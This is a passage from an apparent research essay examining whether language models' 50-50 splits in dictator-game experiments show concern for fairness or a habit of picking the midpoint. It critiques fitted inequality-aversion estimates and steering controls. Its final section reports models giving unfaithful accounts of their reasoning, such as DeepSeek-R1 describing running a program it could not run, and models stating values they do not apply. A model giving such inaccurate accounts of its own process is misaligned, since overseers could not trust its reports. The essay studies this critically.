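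These results can't come from a habit of choosing the midpoint on every question, but they could come from a habit of choosing it only when dividing something between people. Rewording can't distinguish this narrower habit from a concern for equality, because the midpoint is also the equal split in every version. When OLMo 2's answer drops from 54 percent to 5.9 percent, either the habit or the concern for equality could have lost its influence.

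The new stories also suggest different customs. People rarely sell currency at half price, and a landlord who lowers the rent is more likely to take off 10 percent than 50. The models may have given the usual amount for each situation. This would also explain why Gemma 3's answer *rose* from zero to about 13 percent in the rent versions, which greater selfishness cannot. After reading the models' reasoning, Cook and colleagues suggest another cause: the disguises made the problem look less like the games in the academic literature, so the models relied less on what they had learned about those games. (One of the rent prompts asks how much the landlord *will* offer, so it calls for a prediction and not a choice.)

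Giving a model a persona had less effect than changing the story. Cook and colleagues assigned 60 fictional personas, with details such as age, job and education. The persona and its place in the prompt explained 65 percent of the variation in Gemma 3's offers, but less than 6 percent in each of the other six models compared.

### Why the estimated inequality aversion can't decide the matter

Cook and colleagues based their estimates of inequality aversion on a Fehr–Schmidt formula fitted to the dictator offers. With the pot set to 1, their formula for the value of an offer p is

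v(p) = (1 − p) − α · max(1 − 2p, 0) − β · max(2p − 1, 0).

In this version, α is the weight on being ahead and β the weight on being behind, the reverse of Fehr and Schmidt's notation.

For offers below half, the gap between the players is 1 − 2p, which is twice the distance from the offer to the midpoint, 2 × (0.5 − p). A formula for a player who dislikes leaving the middle of the range would therefore be the inequality-aversion formula with α and β relabeled. A model with a midpoint habit and no concern for the other player would score high on inequality aversion. A multiplier m would remove the ambiguity, because the gap would become 1 − (1 + m)p while the distance to the midpoint stayed the same.

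The size of the estimates is another reason for doubt. Cook and colleagues report them as logarithms. Converted back, α is 0.17 for Llama 4 Maverick and between about 1.5 and 3.7 for the other eight models with estimates, compared with 0.42 in the human benchmark. Gemma 3 has no estimate because its offers never varied. If the estimates were right, eight of the nine models would throw away their own money just to reduce their lead, which Fehr and Schmidt's model rules out. A habit of choosing the midpoint doesn't imply this. An experiment could test whether models do this by letting one that is ahead throw away some of its own money.

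The data do not determine the size of α. The fitted model also includes random variation, measured by λ, and the probability of each offer depends only on how steeply v rises up to half and how steeply it falls beyond half, each divided by λ. These two quantities are not enough to determine α, β and λ separately. For Phi 4, the published estimates are roughly α = 1.48, β = 1.82 and λ = 0.31, but values of 0.75, 0.08 and 0.08 predict practically the same offers. Offers can peak at half only if α is above 0.5, so a language model that usually offers half will always seem more averse to being ahead than the human benchmark, and the comparison adds little to the observation that the model often offered half.

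### What arithmetic puzzles can control for

Steering experiments face a similar problem. When Zhang and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B to be more generous in the standard dictator game, its gifts moved towards half. Their control, a placebo test, used three well-known arithmetic puzzles:

- A bat and a ball cost $12 together, and the bat costs $10 more than the ball. How much is the ball? (The answer is 1, but 2 is tempting.)
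- Five machines make five widgets in five minutes. How many minutes do 100 machines need for 100 widgets? (The answer is 5, but 100 is tempting.)
- A patch of lily pads doubles every day and covers a lake in eight days. When did it cover half the lake? (The answer is day 7, but 4 is tempting.)

Steering hardly changed the answers, but the puzzles have no range with a middle that it could pull the model towards. The lily-pad puzzle comes closest to a test because its tempting wrong answer, 4, is half of eight. If steering had encouraged halving in general, 4 might have become more common, but it did not. This is weak evidence, because steering that would easily change the size of a gift, where no answer is wrong, can fail to change a puzzle answer when the model is confident of the right one.

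Zhang and colleagues also ran two tasks that would make better controls. In one, the model divides $100 between a safe option and a risky investment that is equally likely to return double or nothing. In the other, it divides $100 between money today and an investment that pays 10 percent more after a year. In both, answers range from 0 to 100 and there is no second player. Steering towards the middle should raise low investments and lower high ones, while concern for another player should have no direct effect. The researchers included these tasks because social preferences may be linked to attitudes to risk and time. They published the results as plots without averages. Averages for several rates of return would show whether the steered answers gather around 50.

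The steering experiment by Cook and colleagues has the same gap, because an offer of half was again both the fair split and the midpoint. They built their steering vector from pairs of prompts that described the model as either a rational optimizer or a fair and equitable agent. In the dictator game, the vector moved offers towards zero in one direction and towards half in the other. At extreme strengths, it even moved Gemma 3 towards half.

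### Do stated reasons of fairness help?

Models often give fairness as the reason for an even split. Several findings suggest that these explanations often don't describe how the model arrived at the number, so they may not be good evidence that it chose the split because it was fair.

Some of the models' explanations do not fit the game they were playing. In the dictator game by Cook and colleagues, Phi 4 justified an offer of 40 percent partly by noting that offers of 40 to 50 percent are commonly accepted. Acceptance is irrelevant in this game because Player A keeps the whole pot after a refusal, so Phi 4 seems to have repeated an argument about the ultimatum game. Gemma 3 made the same mistake but offered almost nothing, on the grounds that the other player would prefer something to nothing. When Mistral Small 3.1 played an accountant, it correctly noted that a refusal would leave it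 with everything, but it still offered 45 percent, citing its professional values and the need for both sides to have a reason to accept.

Other explanations describe steps the model did not take. The version of DeepSeek-R1 that Coronado-Blázquez tested writes out its reasoning before it answers. Its reasoning often described running a computer program to get a random number, although the model had no way to run one. The model also often gave a different number from the one its reasoning ended on. In about 10 percent of cases, it considered a central value such as 50 and immediately rejected it.

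Asking for a reason can also change the choice. In the first currency version, OLMo 2's average discount fell from 38.5 to about 17 percent when it had to give a reason. In the trust game by Mei and colleagues, GPT-4 returned the equal-gain amount more often when it had to explain itself. But in the dictator game by Cook and colleagues, the request changed average offers by at most about 6 percentage points, so the explanations there at least accompany offers similar to those made without the request.

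The values a model expresses may also differ from the ones it applies. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, Vitali and Banaji (2026) asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to estimate whether a man or a woman at a hospital was the doctor, given which of them had performed surgery. Both models took into account how many men and women work in each profession, but condemned a hypothetical person who reasoned the same way. That task is far from dividing money, but the result is a reason not to treat a model's praise of fairness as proof that fairness guided its own choice.

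A stated reason is more useful when it can be tested. "Half is fair" fits any answer of 50 in the standard game. But suppose gifts are tripled, and a model works out that giving 25 leaves both players with 75, then gives 25. Its reason and its choice both depend on the payoffs, so an experimenter can change the multiplier and check whether they still agree. If the model keeps giving 50 when the multiplier changes and still calls its choice equal, its explanation is wrong.
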